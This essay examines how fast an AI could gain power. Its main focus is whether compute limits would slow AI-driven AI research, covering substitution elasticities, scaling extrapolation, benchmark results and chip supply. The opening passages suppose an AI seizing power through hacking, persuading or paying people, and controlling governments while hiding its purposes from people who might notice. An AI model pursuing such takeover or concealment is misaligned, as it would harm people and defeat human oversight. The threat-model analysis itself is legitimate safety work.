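An AI might not need new physical technology to gain power. It could try breaking into computers, persuading or paying people, and taking control of existing machines. The growing number of robots in factories and armies makes this easier to imagine than it was in 2022. Slow experiments would hardly delay such a plan, although the AI would still have to predict how people would react.

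*Contra EY* replies that an AI would still depend on people for electricity, chips and spare parts. Even a pencil needs wood, graphite, rubber and metal from supply chains that employ millions of people. An AI that got rid of those people too soon would eventually stop working. This is a strong objection to plans that involve getting rid of people, but an AI that controlled governments or companies could leave most workers in their jobs.

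#### Whether people would notice

The longer the experiments take, the more likely the project is to be discovered. A 1% chance of exposure each month adds up to a 45% chance over five years and 97% over 30 years. Running fewer experiments each month would lower the monthly risk but make the project take longer.

An AI could also work in the open. If it was supposed to be developing medicines or better robots, it could run thousands of experiments with people's help, and most of them might be genuine. One reader of *Contra EY* thought that secrecy could slow an AI down a lot, but that with human cooperation it would work significantly faster than human researchers. *Contra EY* predicts that the AI would spend decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and experiments, supposedly to improve their lives. In that forecast, people would see nearly everything the AI was building, but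 the delay would help them only if they realised why the AI was building it.

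## AI research: experiments that run on computers

Researchers test new AI methods by running them on computers, so an AI could work on improving AI without needing patients or a factory. Many takeover scenarios depend on this work going quickly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea of AI improving AI to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would bring an "intelligence explosion". In AI 2027, this kind of research leads from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

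Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that automating AI research may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the research runs short of something else. People argue most about a shortage of computing power.

### Too few chips

In a typical experiment, a researcher changes the training method, trains a model with it and measures whether the model improved. Training a small model may take an hour on one chip. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months.

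The supply of chips limits how many AI experiments a company can run. With enough chips, it can finish any training run it plans, though not all of them at once. This differs from a computation that is too hard for any existing machine, such as trying every key of a good cipher. If the company's chips double, it can run about twice as many experiments.

Unlike a drug trial, a training run also gets shorter, up to a point, if the company spreads it over more chips. But rounds of experiments still have to run one after another when each depends on the result of the last.

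The usual test for the main bottleneck needs a change for AI research. AI systems that do research think with the same kind of chips that they use for experiments, so making all computation unlimited would remove the limits on both thinking and experiments. To see how much research would gain from better thinking alone, we have to make only the computing for thinking unlimited and keep the computing for experiments fixed. Experiments use most of a laboratory's computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

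### Can better ideas replace computing?

Optimists expect a better researcher to choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test each idea in a large run. Naam's model of self-improvement can't settle this because effort is its only input.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If companies respond by using 3% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 3. If they hardly change the mix, it is close to 0. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements, so adding more of one does little without more of the other, just as a hundred bakers sharing one oven can't bake much more bread than two bakers could.

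The table shows how much research effort grows if thinking increases but computing for experiments stays fixed. It uses the standard formula and gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double the effort.

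The result also depends on the weight given to thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 for research in general and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up about 70% of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking then multiplies effort by 126. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of training models. Using a third as the weight reduces the multiplier to 10.

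The figure of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on wages, staff numbers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this means that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

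But the best models also grew over those years. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best model, each experiment came to cost more, even though each calculation cost less. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same data support both the top and bottom rows of the table.

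The data are also limited to 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it was nine times as much as the final training runs used. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The data also end before AI did much of the research, so they can't show what happens when the amount of thinking grows a thousandfold.

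Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Based on the speed-ups that AI companies report, they put the actual figure at about 9% and think it is rising.

That calculation relies partly on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and it doesn't settle how soon computing would become the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental bottlenecks out of its model. A company could learn more by randomly varying how much labour and computing each team gets. As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

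### From small runs to large ones

Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments correctly show which methods will work best in large training runs. Suppose an old training method makes 100 errors on a test after a small run, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts its errors by 20%. A new method starts at 120 errors, but each tenfold increase cuts them by 25%. The old method looks better in the small run, but the new one makes slightly fewer errors once computing has increased a thousandfold.

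| Size of run | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 64 | 68 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 21 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest size would reject the new method, even though it is better at full size. Tests at two sizes could show that it was catching up, and the researcher could then predict that it would overtake the old one. Whitfill and Wu note that if experiments a thousandth of full size could predict full-size results accurately, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Better reasoning might help with such predictions, but they fail if a method starts to behave differently at a size nobody has tried.

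One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better methods cut the computing needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements may therefore barely show up in small runs. If so, an AI with a fixed supply of chips would run out of new sizes of training run to learn from.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

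In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models chose the experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took them 40.

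So on these problems, better choices replaced computing. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The problems also suited AI because every solution got a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

In a test of whether extra thinking saves experiments, making Opus 5.0 think longer while it waited for results raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement. Models could also save computing by predicting a result instead of running the experiment. The accuracy of their predictions is about halfway between that of a naive guess that the next score will equal the last and the best that random variation allows.

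None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the problems may not have needed one.

The AI company Prime Intellect found much the same when it had agents improve a model's training without internet access. It tried recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked best all resembled ones already in the research literature. But the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

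Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

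Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so computing didn't hold them back. They gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to be informative. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but both models are now several months old. For now, agents seem to save computing when someone has already defined the goal and how to measure it, but use it poorly otherwise.

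### The sudden fall in loss

Progress at AI companies might show whether computing is holding research back. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain calculated from 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

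Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing. OpenAI must therefore have found better methods, used much more computing, or both. A plot of loss against time can't distinguish these explanations, so the acceleration doesn't show that better methods have replaced the need for more computing.

A commenter, gw, suggests that the acceleration could have happened without help from AI. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the start of the acceleration as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, much of the jump was a delayed gain that can't happen again in the same way.

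Loss is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

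Other measures of progress have sped up too, and people disagree about why. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research, even though computing power hasn't been growing any faster. Strong versions of the bottleneck argument imply that such a speed-up is impossible. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the limit later.

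The blogger nostalgebraist, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), doubts that AI labour caused the faster progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which the two companies adopted at different times, could explain both changes. If so, Davidson's strongest evidence no longer counts against an early bottleneck.

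### What more chips would change

The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but the computing used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at four to five times a year since 2010. If a company's chips grew 3.3-fold a year while the computing needed to train its largest model grew 4.5-fold, then after three years it could run only about 40% as many full-size experiments as at the start. It could avoid this by letting its models grow more slowly or by learning to rely on smaller tests.

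AI systems that do research also use chips that their experiments need. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't keep growing for long without taking chips from the experiments the AI is supposed to run.

Better judgement could grow faster than the chip supply. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles about every seven months. Nobody has shown that these efficiency gains carry over to the largest runs. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and hasn't sped up recently.

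If an intelligence explosion took three months, the number of chips would grow by only about 35% in that time. The AI could design better chips almost immediately, but they would still be in production when the three months ended.
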